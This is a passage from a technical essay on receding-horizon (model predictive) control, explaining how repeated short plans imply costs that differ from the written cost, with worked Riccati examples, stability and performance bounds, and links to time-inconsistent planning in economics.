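# Where values lie in systems that act by repeated short-horizon optimization

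## How a receding-horizon system acts, and what its values could be

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a machine by repeatedly planning a short way ahead. A computer works out the course of action that best meets its objective over the next few seconds or minutes, carries out only the first step, measures the result, and plans again from there. The method is also called receding-horizon control, because the period it plans over moves forward with time. Receding-horizon controllers regulate refineries and power systems, fly drones and steer cars.

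Each plan minimizes a cost that somebody wrote into the program, but the machine carries out only the first step of a plan before making a new one. An hour of driving at ten plans a second therefore consists of the first steps of 36,000 different plans. Nothing guarantees that this sequence minimizes the written cost or does what its designers hoped for. Reading the cost may therefore not be enough to tell what the machine will pursue, and the machine's values, if the word applies, may not lie in the cost alone. Someone who has to specify such a system, audit it, or judge what it did in an accident must first decide where to look for its values.

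### The loop

Take a car that plans three seconds ahead and replans ten times a second. The rate is realistic: Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, put the trajectory planner of a small drone at about 10 Hz, with a flight controller beneath it that runs at about 200 Hz and tracks whatever trajectory the planner last produced. Every tenth of a second, the car's computer goes through the same cycle:

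1. It estimates the state. Software combines the readings of cameras, wheel sensors and satellite positioning into one best guess of where the car is, how fast it is moving, and what is around it.
2. It predicts. For any candidate series of steering and braking commands, a model of the car gives the position and speed that would follow after 0.1 seconds, 0.2 seconds, and so on up to three seconds.
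3. It optimizes. A solver searches for the series of thirty commands with the lowest total cost.
4. It sends the first command to the wheels and brakes.
5. It discards the other twenty-nine and returns to the first step.

Discarding most of each plan lets the system use new measurements, as Gammelli and colleagues explain. A plan of this kind is a fixed list of commands, with no branch for a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. The car responds to the pedestrian only because the next plan starts from a fresh estimate of the state. Many programs keep the leftover commands as a first guess for the next search, but the car does not have to carry them out.

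The closed loop is what the car actually does as it carries out the first command of each plan. *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections* (2025) distinguishes it from the plans by writing $x_{k|t}$ for the state $k$ steps ahead as predicted at time $t$. A plan made at time $t$ runs through $x_{0|t}, x_{1|t}, x_{2|t}$, while the closed loop runs through the first state of each successive plan, $x_{0|0}, x_{0|1}, x_{0|2}$.

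### The problem behind each plan

Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, a standard textbook, give the general form of what the solver has to do. From the current state $x$, it must choose actions $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ so as to

$$\text{minimize}\quad \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k, u_k) + V_f(x_N)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0 = x,\quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k),\quad (x_k, u_k) \in Z,\quad x_N \in X_f .$$

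The function $f$ is the prediction model, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Engineers derive it from physics or fit it to data, and the most common version is deterministic. The number $N$ is the horizon, which is thirty steps for the car.

The stage cost $\ell$ assigns a number to each step of the plan. For the car, it might add up the squared distance from the centre of the lane, the squared departure from a target speed, and the squared effort of steering and braking. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) calls this a tracking cost, because it penalizes distance from a reference, and contrasts it with an economic cost, which directly measures something people care about, such as time, energy or money. The terminal cost $V_f$ applies to the last state of the plan and stands in for all later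 costs. Many designers set it to zero, which does less harm when the horizon is longer, but a longer horizon takes more computing.

The sets $Z$ and $X_f$ hold the constraints, and $X_f$ applies only to the plan's final state. A hard constraint rules out any plan that breaks it, such as one that turns the wheels further than they can go or puts the car inside a parked lorry. At some point, no plan may satisfy all the hard constraints, and the solver then has no answer to return. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a car that, with too short a horizon, brakes too late for an obstacle and ends up in a state from which it cannot stop in time. Designers therefore often make a constraint soft, so that a plan may break it but incurs a specified penalty.

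The solver can find the true minimum quickly when the model is linear, the cost is quadratic and the limits are simple. Rawlings and colleagues warn that the true minimum is usually too difficult to find when the model is nonlinear. A real car's plan may therefore be only the best among similar plans.

Behind the short problem stands a long one. Given unlimited computing, one would minimize the stage cost over the whole future and forget about horizons. The lowest total cost attainable from a state $x$ is the value function, $V(x)$, and it satisfies an equation that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

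$$V(x) = \min_{u}\,\bigl\{\ell(x,u) + V(f(x,u))\bigr\}.$$

The least cost from a state is the smallest possible sum of the cost of one step and the least cost from the state it leads to. Anyone who had $V$ could find the best action by looking one step ahead. But computing $V$ for every state becomes impractical once the state has more than a few dimensions, unless the problem is unusually simple. A receding-horizon system uses a short plan with a terminal cost instead.

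### From refineries to robots

When the idea was new, no one could solve such a problem ten times a second. According to Rawlings and colleagues, Propoi proposed a form of the idea in 1963 for linear systems with hard limits on the controls, and Lee and Markus described the whole cycle in their 1967 book on optimal control. Charlie Cutler, an engineer at Shell, included the idea in a doctoral research proposal in 1969, but according to a 2026 article in the trade magazine Control, it stayed largely theoretical for years because computers were too weak. Industrial interest grew rapidly after papers by Richalet and colleagues in 1978 and by Cutler and Ramaker in 1980.

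Gammelli and colleagues give two reasons why the method suited chemical plants. Engineers could write safety limits, such as a maximum temperature, directly into the optimization as constraints. Chemical processes are also slow, so even 1970s computers could finish one plan before the next was due. Cars allow less time for each plan, and *Development of a Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2025 paper, still lists processor speed, memory and better algorithms as what the method needs for wider use in cars.

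Robots now solve these problems tens or hundreds of times a second. Reiter and colleagues list current applications in robotics, energy systems, autonomous driving and process control, where the method began. Some prediction models are now learned from data. *Inverse RL Scene Dynamics Learning for Nonlinear Predictive Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) combines a predictive controller with learned scene dynamics, and *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* (2026) covers work that includes controllers with learned vehicle dynamics. Some robots plan using learned "world models", networks that predict from images and video how a scene will develop.

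### A path that no plan contained

Plans and closed loop can differ even without surprises such as gusts, potholes or errors in the model. Rawlings and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. The state is a single number $x$, such as a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane. Each action adds $u$ to it, so the next state is $x + u$, exactly as the model predicts. The stage cost is $\tfrac12(x^2 + u^2)$, the terminal cost is $\tfrac12 x^2$, the horizon is two steps, and $u$ must lie between −1 and 1.

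Starting from $x = 1$, the optimal plan is to move by −0.6 and then by −0.2, which would bring the car to 0.4 and then to 0.2. The car makes the first move and plans again. The optimal plan from 0.4 starts with a move of −0.24, which takes the car to 0.16 instead of the originally planned 0.2.

| | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan made at time 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | | |
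| Plan made at time 1 | | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.08 | |
| Plan made at time 2 | | | 0.16 | 0.064 | 0.032 |
| Path driven | 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.064 | 0.0256 |

Near the centre, the car carries out the first move of each plan but not the second, because the horizon moves forward with each step. Within a plan, the second move is the last, so it has little future left to improve, and the best correction is half the remaining distance to the centre. When the time for that move arrives, the car makes a new two-step plan in which that move comes first, and the best correction is three fifths. Farther from the centre, the plan and the car's behaviour can agree for a while. From $x = 3$, the plan is to go to 2 and then to 1, and the car does exactly that because the limit on $u$ determines both moves.

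The plans and the actual path would agree everywhere if the terminal cost were the value function, because each plan would then correctly account for all costs beyond its end. Without the limit on $u$, this example's Bellman equation has the solution $V(x) = \tfrac12 \varphi x^2$, where $\varphi \approx 1.618$ is the golden ratio. With this $V$ as the terminal cost, the plan from 1 goes to about 0.382 and then 0.146, and the car follows the same path.

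The discrepancy makes almost no difference here. Over an unlimited future, the path in the table has a total cost of about 0.8095, compared with 0.8090 for the best possible path. Departing from a prediction therefore doesn't prove bad driving. But in the example of the car that brakes too late for an obstacle, the same mechanism leads to a collision.

### Three meanings of "the system's values"

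Suppose the car is approaching a red light at 50 km/h. Its program penalizes driving below the speed limit and heavily penalizes hard braking. A hard constraint keeps the car behind the stop line while the light is red, and the terminal cost is zero. Each plan covers three seconds, in which the car travels about 42 metres at its current speed. Until the line is that close, the lowest-penalty plan is to hold speed, so the car does. But a gentle stop, at 1.5 metres per second squared, needs about 64 metres. Stopping in 42 metres takes 2.3 metres per second squared even if the braking is steady. The first plans to brake use less than that, because they only have to keep the car short of the line for three seconds and can end with it still rolling. The car therefore starts braking late and softly, and has to brake harder than 2.3 metres per second squared before it stops.

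This car values gentle braking if we judge by its *written cost*, the stage and terminal costs in its program. Those costs penalize hard braking heavily, so an auditor who had read only the program would expect early, smooth stops.

A passenger would form a different opinion from the car's driving. An *implied cost* is a stage cost for which the car's actual driving would be optimal over an unlimited future. A system with an unlimited horizon would delay braking like this only if braking had a low cost relative to lost time, so an implied cost for this car assigns a lower cost to harsh braking than the program does. Nobody chose that lower cost; it results from the three-second horizon and the terminal cost of zero. In the lane example, an implied cost can be stated exactly. Near the centre of the lane, the car moves just as it would if it minimized $\tfrac12(0.9x^2 + u^2)$ over an unlimited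 future, instead of the program's $\tfrac12(x^2 + u^2)$.

The *intended objective* is what the designers, or those they answer to, want the system to achieve. Presumably they want passengers to have a smooth ride and arrive on time, and the driver behind to have time to react, though the written cost doesn't include that driver. The intended objective is the hardest of the three to pin down, because it may exist only in people's heads, and the engineers, the company and the road authority may have different ones in mind. Even when they agree, designers often deliberately write down a different objective. Reiter and colleagues note that the stage cost may be an approximation, chosen because a solver can handle it.

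The three can change separately. If the horizon is lengthened to ten seconds, the stop line enters the plans when the car is 139 metres away from it. The car then brakes earlier and more gently, so its implied cost changes even though the stage and terminal costs stay the same. The driver behind is still missing from both.

Lall's lecture notes, *Infinite horizon linear quadratic regulator*, give an example of the opposite case. The state doubles at every step unless the controller acts against it, and the stage cost penalizes only control action. Over an infinite horizon, the optimal policy is to do nothing, which has a total cost of zero but lets the state grow without bound. It is hard to imagine anyone wanting this behaviour, but it is optimal for the cost as written, and a short horizon did not cause it.

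## Working out the cost that repeated short plans actually minimize

The implied weight of 0.9 in the lane example comes from a short calculation that works whenever the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and no constraint is active. The same calculation gives odd results for other controllers. For example, one controller that works quite well has an implied cost that rewards it for being away from its target.

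### From the recursion to the implied cost

Suppose the state is a list of numbers $x$ and the next state is $Ax + Bu$, where $u$ is the action and $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. The target is zero. The stage cost is $x^\top Q x + u^\top R u$, so $Q$ weights departures from the target and $R$ weights action. The terminal cost is $x^\top P_0 x$.

The lowest cost of a plan can be built up backwards from its end. With no steps left, only the terminal cost remains. With $j+1$ steps left, the planner pays for the present step and then, from wherever that step leads, the lowest cost of the remaining $j$ steps. If that remaining cost is $x^\top P_j x$, choosing the best action gives a new quadratic cost, $x^\top P_{j+1} x$, where

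$$P_{j+1} = Q + A^\top P_j A - A^\top P_j B\,(R + B^\top P_j B)^{-1} B^\top P_j A .$$

This formula is the Riccati recursion. The first term is the cost of the present state, the second is the cost of the state the system would reach with no action, and the third is how much the best action reduces the total.

A controller with horizon $N$ has $N-1$ steps left after its first action, so it weights the next state by $P_{N-1}$. Its first action is

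$$u = -Kx, \qquad K = (R + B^\top P_{N-1} B)^{-1} B^\top P_{N-1} A .$$

The later actions in the plan depend on $P_{N-2}, \dots, P_0$, but the controller never carries them out, so it uses $P_{N-1}$ at every step.

Over an unlimited future, the number of steps left never changes, so a single matrix $P$ has to take the place of both $P_{j+1}$ and $P_j$ in the recursion. The result is the algebraic Riccati equation, the form that Bellman's equation takes for linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The controller's matrix $P_{N-1}$ usually fails it, because putting $P_{N-1}$ into the right-hand side gives $P_N$. But adding $P_{N-1} - P_N$ to both sides of the recursion produces

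$$P_{N-1} = \underbrace{(Q + P_{N-1} - P_N)}_{\bar Q_N} + A^\top P_{N-1} A - A^\top P_{N-1} B\,(R + B^\top P_{N-1} B)^{-1} B^\top P_{N-1} A .$$

$P_{N-1}$ satisfies an algebraic Riccati equation with $\bar Q_N$ in place of $Q$. The $N$-step controller therefore meets the long-run optimality condition for the stage cost $x^\top \bar Q_N x + u^\top R u$. $R$ is unchanged from the programmed cost, so the short horizon changes only the state weights. In the lane example, $Q = 1$, $P_1 = 1.5$ and $P_2 = 1.6$, so the two-step controller has $\bar Q_2 = 1 + 1.5 - 1.6 = 0.9$.

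The rearranged equation is called the "fake algebraic Riccati equation", after *Fake algebraic Riccati techniques and stability* (Poubelle, Bitmead and Gevers, 1988). Bitmead, Gevers and colleagues had already used the rearrangement in *Monotonicity and stabilizability properties of solutions of the Riccati difference equation* (1985). They applied it to Kalman filters, which estimate a state from noisy measurements and obey a recursion of the same form. They wanted to know when an engineer can stop updating such a filter at an arbitrary moment and safely keep running it unchanged. The same question applies to a receding-horizon controller, which amounts to a recursion stopped after $N-1$ rounds.

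### A system that triples its error

Take a state that triples at every step unless the controller acts: $x_{\text{next}} = 3x + u$. State and action both have weight 1, and there is no terminal cost. The recursion shrinks to

$$P_{j+1} = 1 + \frac{9P_j}{1+P_j}, \qquad P_0 = 0,$$

which gives 0, 1, 5.5, 8.62, 9.06 and so on, up to a limit of 9.11. A controller with horizon $N$ multiplies the state by $3/(1+P_{N-1})$ at each step.

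| Horizon $N$ | Weight on the next state, $P_{N-1}$ | Implied state weight, $1 + P_{N-1} - P_N$ | State multiplied each step by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | −3.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | −2.12 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 8.62 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Unlimited | 9.11 | 1 | 0.30 |

With a horizon of one step, the plan's cost includes the present state, which no action can change, and the action itself. It omits the state that the action leads to. Doing nothing therefore minimizes the cost, and the state triples, exactly as it would if the state had no weight.

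A two-step plan also includes the next state in its cost, but no states after that. The controller minimizes $u^2 + (3x+u)^2$ by choosing $u = -1.5x$, which halves the next state from $3x$ to $1.5x$. The state then triples again and the next plan again cancels only half of the result, so the state grows by half at every step. Each plan is optimal for the written cost over its two steps, but together the plans drive the state to infinity.

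The three-step controller puts a weight of 5.5 on the next state and multiplies the state by 0.46 at each step, so the system is stable. Its implied weight on the state is nevertheless negative. A controller that penalizes only action, but must eventually bring the state to rest, acts quickly because a correction put off for one step becomes three times as large. Its optimal policy multiplies the state by one third at each step, and penalizing distance from zero as well would make it shrink the state even faster. The three-step controller is slower, so a cost that reproduces its behaviour must reward distance from zero.

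At four steps, the multiplier falls below one third and the implied weight turns positive, but only to about half the weight written in the program. A fifth step brings the implied weight to 0.96. Lall states the general result behind this convergence, which is that the rule $u = -Kx$ approaches the long-run optimal one as the horizon grows, if the actions can steer the system to any state.

### Two solutions, one optimum

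Satisfying the optimality equation is not quite the same as being optimal. In the example, with a state weight $q$, the algebraic Riccati equation becomes

$$p^2 - (8+q)\,p - q = 0,$$

and a quadratic equation generally has two solutions. For the two-step controller's implied weight of −3.5 they are $p = 1$ and $p = 3.5$. The first gives the controller's actual behaviour, in which the state grows by a factor of 1.5. The second gives a different rule, which multiplies the state by two thirds. The two multipliers in this example are always reciprocals, so at most one of the solutions can stabilize the system.

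Completing the square shows which solution is the optimum. Lecture slides from the University of Pisa give the argument in continuous time, and for the example it takes one line. If $p$ solves the equation and $K = 3p/(1+p)$, then over $T$ steps

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} (q x_k^2 + u_k^2) = p\,x_0^2 - p\,x_T^2 + (1+p)\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} (u_k + K x_k)^2 .$$

Suppose the state must eventually settle at zero. Then the term $p\,x_T^2$ vanishes, and the total can't fall below $p\,x_0^2$. The rule $u = -Kx$ reaches that minimum if it makes the state settle. With the solution $p = 1$, it doesn't, so the two-step controller is not a long-run optimum for its own implied weight. It isn't optimal without the settling requirement either, because with a weight of −3.5, the total keeps falling as the state grows, and no minimum exists.

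The three-step controller passes. Its equation has two solutions, 5.5 and 0.38, and the controller uses 5.5, the stabilizing one. The controller is optimal for a weight of −2.12 among all the ways of bringing the state to rest. The one-step controller is a borderline case. With a state weight of zero, doing nothing is optimal if the state is free to grow, but if the state has to settle, the other solution, $p = 8$, gives the optimal controller.

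*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the same warning for continuous time, where the equation can have several solutions, not all of which represent the long-run optimum. Anyone who computes an implied cost should therefore check separately that the closed loop is stable, because the fake Riccati equation holds for every horizon, including those at which the machine would crash.

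### When the implied weight is non-negative

The sign of the implied weight depends on how fast the matrices $P_0, P_1, P_2, \dots$ change. With no terminal cost, they never decrease, because a longer plan adds the costs of more steps. The implied weight $Q + P_{N-1} - P_N$ is therefore never larger than the written weight $Q$, and it is negative when the increase from $P_{N-1}$ to $P_N$ exceeds $Q$. In the example, $P$ rises by 4.5 between the first and second rounds, more than the written weight of 1, so the implied weight is negative.

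If the sequence falls or stays level instead, the implied weight is at least as large as the written one. Bitmead and colleagues proved that once $P_{j+1}$ is no larger than $P_j$, every later matrix is no larger than the one before it. Under mild conditions, every controller in the sequence then stabilizes the system, whatever its horizon. The usual way to start such a sequence is to set a large enough terminal cost. With a terminal weight of 10 in the example, the recursion starts at 10, drops to 9.18 and keeps falling. Even the one-step controller then multiplies the state by 0.27, and its implied weight is 1.82.

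"Large enough" is harder to define in systems with several state variables. Bitmead and colleagues had expected that any starting matrix above the long-run $P$ would give a falling sequence, but they found a counterexample. They also found a sequence that starts and ends with stable filters but passes through an unstable one. For a controller, the counterpart would be a horizon that stabilizes the system, a slightly longer one that doesn't, and a much longer one that does again. They remarked that the Riccati equation's behaviour "can often be counterintuitive", and they listed their failed conjectures so that others would not repeat them.

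A falling sequence is sufficient for stability but not necessary, as the third and fourth rows of the table show. In *Finite Receding Horizon Linear Quadratic Control*, Nevistić and Primbs derived stability conditions that apply to any terminal weight and can be computed from the Riccati recursion. The earlier results based on the fake equation are special cases of these conditions.

### Nonlinear systems

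Nothing in the rearrangement really depends on matrices. Write $V_N(x)$ for the lowest cost of an $N$-step plan from $x$. For any dynamics $f$ and stage cost $\ell$,

$$V_N(x) = \min_u \{\ell(x,u) + V_{N-1}(f(x,u))\},$$

and adding $V_{N-1}(x) - V_N(x)$ to both sides turns this into Bellman's equation for $V_{N-1}$, with the stage cost

$$\bar\ell(x,u) = \ell(x,u) + V_{N-1}(x) - V_N(x).$$

The implied cost is the written cost minus whatever one more step of planning would add to the cost of the plan. When the car approaching a red light is at a distance where an extra step brings the stop line into the plan, that step adds more than it otherwise would, so the formula lowers the cost of being there at speed. The earlier description of the same driving lowered the cost of harsh braking instead of the cost of the car's state, so more than one cost can fit the same driving.

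Magni and Sepulchre (1997), in *Stability margins of nonlinear receding horizon control via inverse optimality*, extended the fake Riccati equation to nonlinear continuous-time systems and showed that several kinds of receding-horizon controller are optimal for some cost over an infinite horizon. Magni, Nijmeijer and van der Schaft (2001), in *A receding-horizon approach to the nonlinear H∞ control problem*, did the derivation for the harder case in which an opponent chooses disturbances to maximize the cost. Their implied cost is the written cost minus the rate at which the plan's value rises with the horizon. The result requires that a longer horizon never raise that value, which they ensure with a suitable terminal cost and terminal region.

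The benefit for engineers is robustness. A controller that is optimal over an unlimited future tolerates certain errors in its actuators, and inverse optimality gives the receding-horizon controller the same tolerance. For the laws that Magni and colleagues study, the system stays stable when the actuators deliver anything from just over half of the commanded action to many times as much. This wide range depends on continuous time. In the tripling example, which moves in discrete steps, even the long-run optimal rule tolerates only between 0.74 and 1.48 times the commanded action.

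The theorem also assumes that the control law is smooth. Hard constraints tend to put kinks in it, for instance where the steering reaches its stop. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover a car at the limit of its steering or brakes, and accident investigators often have to examine those moments.

### How much worse than the optimum

An implied cost doesn't show how much written cost the behaviour incurs. *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (2026) points out that the construction of a receding-horizon controller doesn't show this either. In the tripling example, both the implied cost and the written cost incurred can be computed exactly. Starting from $x = 1$, the lowest possible total written cost is 9.11. The three-step controller's total is 9.46, which is 3.8% higher, and the four-step controller's total is about 0.03% above the minimum. The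 one-step and two-step controllers have infinite totals.

So a controller whose implied weight has the wrong sign can still come within 4% of the best possible performance. The negative weight here reflects a correction that is slightly too gentle, since the three-step rule is $u = -2.54x$ and the optimal one is $u = -2.70x$. Near the limit of what non-negative weights can produce, a small change in behaviour corresponds to a large change in the implied weight.

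For systems too complicated to solve exactly, control theorists use a bound. Suppose that every real step lowers the cost of the best plan by at least a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the stage cost paid at that step:

$$V_N(x_{\text{next}}) \le V_N(x) - \alpha\,\ell(x,u), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1 .$$

When these inequalities are summed over the whole future, the intermediate values of $V_N$ cancel, leaving $\alpha$ times the closed loop's total cost at most $V_N(x_0)$. Without a terminal cost, $V_N(x_0)$ is no larger than the long-run optimum, because the short plan leaves out everything after its end. The closed loop therefore costs at most $1/\alpha$ times the optimum. *Stabilization of Parabolic Time-Varying PDEs using Certified Reduced-Order Receding Horizon Control* (2025) uses this argument for equations like those that describe heat flow. In the tripling example with three steps, $\alpha$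 is 0.91, so the bound allows an excess of 10%, while the true excess is 3.8%. With two steps, no positive $\alpha$ exists.

*On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent bound of this type. The controller plans $N$ steps, adds a tail of $M$ further steps, and multiplies the tail's cost by a factor $\lambda$ of at least $1/\alpha$. The paper proves that the closed loop then costs at most $\lambda$ times the long-run optimum from any starting state in a computable region. Its numerical example has two state variables. One of them doubles at every step if left alone, has a low weight, and adds a lot to the cost when controlled, which is roughly where short plans do worst. Without a terminal cost, plans of fewer than six steps fail to stabilize the system. At six steps $\alpha$ is 0.7608, so with the smallest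 permitted $\lambda$ the closed loop costs at most about 31% more than the optimum.

A larger $\lambda$ enlarges the region with a guarantee but weakens the guarantee. Perez and colleagues plot regions for values up to 10,000, where the general bound guarantees only that the cost stays below 10,000 times the optimum. The plan's computed cost is also an upper bound and may be much tighter.

Other results extend such bounds to more complicated cases. Primbs and Nevistić, in *Constrained Finite Receding Horizon Linear Quadratic Control*, showed that with linear dynamics and linear constraints, a long enough horizon keeps the problem solvable and the system stable, and that engineers can compute a sufficient length and a performance bound in advance. Azmi and Rodrigues (2026), in *Receding Horizon Control with Sensor-Induced Positive Semidefinite State Penalization*, treat stage costs that measure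 only part of the state. A falling cost then does not prove that the whole system is settling, so their result also assumes that deviations in the unmeasured part eventually show up in the measured part or die out by themselves.

A wrong prediction model creates a separate difficulty. According to *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026), earlier bounds that allow for model error generally get worse as the horizon grows and fail for an infinite horizon. The paper derives bounds that hold for all horizons at once.

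### Can any behaviour be given a cost?

A sceptic might object that finding an implied cost proves very little, because some cost can be found for almost anything. Any rule $u = -Kx$ is optimal if the cost at each step is $(u + Kx)^2$, since following the rule makes this cost zero and it can never be negative. Even the two-step controller has such a cost, $(u + 1.5x)^2$, as long as nobody requires the state to settle. But a cost built this way only restates the behaviour, and if all implied costs were like this, they would add nothing to a record of what the machine did.

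The objection still holds if the cost must be positive whenever the state or the action is not zero, so that a system that runs away incurs unlimited cost. In *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) proved that every stabilizing linear rule is optimal for infinitely many quadratic costs of this kind. Their aim was to let an engineer who already has a well-tuned linear controller find a cost that makes a predictive controller behave identically until a constraint comes into play.

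Their proof needs cross terms, which multiply state and action together, so that the price of an action depends on where the system is. With a cross term, the three-step controller from the table, whose implied weight was −2.12, is also optimal for

$$4.89x^2 + 4.15xu + u^2,$$

which is positive everywhere except at zero. The two costs look as if they belonged to different machines. Yet the identity from completing the square shows that they rank every way of bringing the state to rest in the same order. Each is equal to a fixed amount that depends on the starting point plus a multiple of the summed $(u + 2.54x)^2$. The written cost has this form too, with 2.70 in the place of 2.54. With a single action, then, the sceptic is largely right: over complete trajectories that settle, an implied quadratic cost contains no more information than the rule that the controller follows.

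With several actions, costs that lead to the same rule can differ more. They may penalize departures from the rule differently, and they can lead to different behavior once a constraint prevents the machine from following it. Zanon and Bemporad use this freedom to adjust how a controller behaves at its limits.

The claim is more informative when the form of the cost is fixed beforehand. The program in the example charges separately for distance and for effort, with no cross term, so it is natural to require an implied cost of the same form, and many rules have no such cost. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman worked out which rules do have one, for continuous-time linear systems with one input. His test uses a quantity called the return difference. To measure it, an engineer cuts the feedback loop where the command enters the machine, feeds in a sine wave, subtracts what comes back around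 the loop from what went in, and divides the result by the input. Kalman proved that a stable rule is optimal for a non-negative cost if and only if the size of the return difference is at least one at every frequency.

For the system $\dot x = x + u$, whose state grows by itself, and the rule $u = -kx$, the squared size of the return difference at frequency $\omega$ is

$$\frac{\omega^2 + (k-1)^2}{\omega^2 + 1}.$$

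The rule stabilizes the system whenever $k$ exceeds 1, but the fraction is at least one at every frequency only if $k$ is at least 2. A rule with $k = 1.5$ therefore stabilizes the system, but no non-negative weight on the state makes it optimal, because the weight needed is $k(k-2)$, or −0.75. Rules with $k$ between 1 and 2 bring the state back more slowly than it would run away without control, and the three-step controller is odd in the same way.

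The tripling example has a similar dividing line. A linear rule stabilizes the system if the state is multiplied at each step by a number between −1 and 1. With a positive weight on action and a non-negative weight on distance, only multipliers above zero and up to one third are optimal, about a sixth of the stable range. Rules that overshoot the target, with multipliers below zero, have no cost of this form even if the weight on distance is allowed to be negative. Checking whether a controller has an implied cost in the program's own form is therefore informative whether or not one exists.

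For nonlinear systems, the form of the cost has to be fixed even more carefully. In *Locally optimal controllers and globally inverse optimal controllers*, Benachour, Stein Shiromoto and Andrieu (2018) study control Lyapunov functions, which measure distance from the target in a way that some available action can always reduce. They prove that, for a broad class of systems, such a function is the value function of some cost with a non-negative penalty on the state, provided it has the right shape near the target. Their proof lets the penalty on action vary from place to place and lowers it, region by region, until the penalty on the state is positive. An analyst with the same freedom could find a plausible-looking cost for a car that brakes late by lowering the penalty on braking exactly where the car happened to brake.

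## Choosing the horizon and pricing what lies beyond it

A plan of $N$ steps ignores whatever comes after its end unless a terminal cost or constraint stands in for it. The choice of $N$ therefore determines how much the system will give up now for a later benefit. A two-state example shows this.

### A fault that no plan repairs

Suppose a machine has a fault that costs 1 at every step, and a repair that costs 12 would fix it immediately and permanently. The controller plans ten steps ahead and has no terminal cost. Over those ten steps, leaving the fault alone costs 10, repairing it now costs 12, and repairing it later costs 12 plus 1 for every step of waiting. The controller therefore leaves the fault alone. Each later plan starts from the same state, so the controller never makes the repair. After 1,000 steps the fault has cost 1,000, whereas repairing it at the start would have cost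 12.

Even if the written costs are accurate, a ten-step plan can credit the repair with at most ten steps of savings, so this controller never makes a repair that costs more than 10, however long the machine will run. Without a terminal cost, the horizon limits the cost the controller will accept for any lasting improvement. (Some proposals for training AI safely keep the horizon short for this reason, so that the system gains nothing by investing in distant outcomes.) A nine-step plan from the faulty state costs 9 and a ten-step plan costs 10, so the implied cost of leaving the fault for a step is $1 + 9 - 10 = 0$, and the controller behaves like a long-run optimizer that assigns no cost to the fault.

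A machine that plans with a ten-step receding horizon always plans as if it will be scrapped in ten steps. If it really were going to be scrapped then, ten steps would be the right horizon for the first plan, but the next plan should cover nine steps and the one after it eight.

The controller would repair the machine immediately if the horizon were 13 steps, or if the horizon stayed at ten and a machine still faulty at the end of the plan incurred a terminal cost of 3. Either change raises the cost of leaving the fault to 13. In this example, a longer horizon can substitute for a higher terminal cost, and vice versa, because the repair happens whenever their sum exceeds 12. With ten steps, a rough estimate of the terminal cost will do, since anything above 2 is enough, but with one step it has to exceed 11. The value function assigns the faulty state a cost of 12, and with that terminal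 cost even one-step plans are optimal.

### A repair that every plan contains

Now let the plan cover 30 steps, but give every step after the present one a weight of 0.7.

| Plan | Cost as the controller computes it |
|---|---|
| Repair now | 12 |
| Repair at the next step | 1 + 0.7 × 12 = 9.4 |
| Repair at the step after that | 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 × 12 = 10.1 |
| Never repair | 1 + 29 × 0.7 = 21.3 |

The lowest-cost plan is to wait one step and then repair. After that step the machine is still faulty, so the controller plans again and gets the same four numbers. It keeps scheduling the repair but never carries it out. A longer horizon doesn't help, because it only raises the cost of never repairing, which already isn't the lowest-cost plan. A terminal cost on the faulty state doesn't help either, since every plan the controller chooses ends with the fault repaired.

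In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) described this pattern in people. Someone who plans future consumption and remains free to reconsider will generally not follow the plan, even if every expectation behind it comes true. For example, people put off unpleasant tasks until tomorrow, then put them off again, which Strotz called the "mañana effect". He proved that plans survive reconsideration only if the weight of future dates falls at a constant rate. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same whether judged in 1956 or in 1957. The repair example breaks this rule because the next two steps count equally now, but once the first becomes the present, it counts 1 and the second counts 0.7.

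If the weights do fall at a constant rate, such as 1, 0.7, 0.49 and so on, the total penalty for never repairing the fault is at most 3.33, and the plan leaves it unrepaired. The machine behaves exactly as it did before, but anyone who reads the plan can now see that the fault will be left and object.

A receding horizon by itself breaks Strotz's rule, because it gives full weight to steps inside the horizon and none to steps outside it, and the boundary moves. This is why the car in the lane example made the first move of each plan but not the second.

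One of Strotz's two solutions is precommitment, in which people bind themselves to today's plan. A controller could do the same by carrying out the first two commands of each plan before making a new one. The fault would then be gone after two steps at a true cost of 13, but the controller would ignore one round of measurements. Similarly, Strotz argued that people don't bind themselves more often because they are unsure of the future and will give something up to keep their options open.

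The other solution is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. In the example, waiting $d$ steps for a repair that actually happens costs $8.7 + 0.7d$. That is less than 12 for up to four steps, but 12.2 for five. A planner that correctly predicted its own later plans would therefore leave the fault unrepaired for at most four steps.

Economists have also studied planners who keep revising their plans, which is the receding-horizon loop applied to a whole economy. Maćkowiak (2010), in *Adaptive Rolling Plans Are Good*, traces the procedure to S. M. Goldman's 1968 paper on optimal growth and "continual planning revision". In Maćkowiak's model each plan covers just two periods, yet the economy approaches its best sustainable state so quickly that the total utility lost along the way stays finite. Such short plans work because each must leave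 the economy with the stocks it began with. Without that condition, a plan would use up everything in its last period. Kaganovich (1985), in *Efficiency of Sliding Plans in a Linear Model with Time-Dependent Technology*, needed a sufficiently long horizon for his result on an economy whose technology changes over time.

### Constraining the end of a plan

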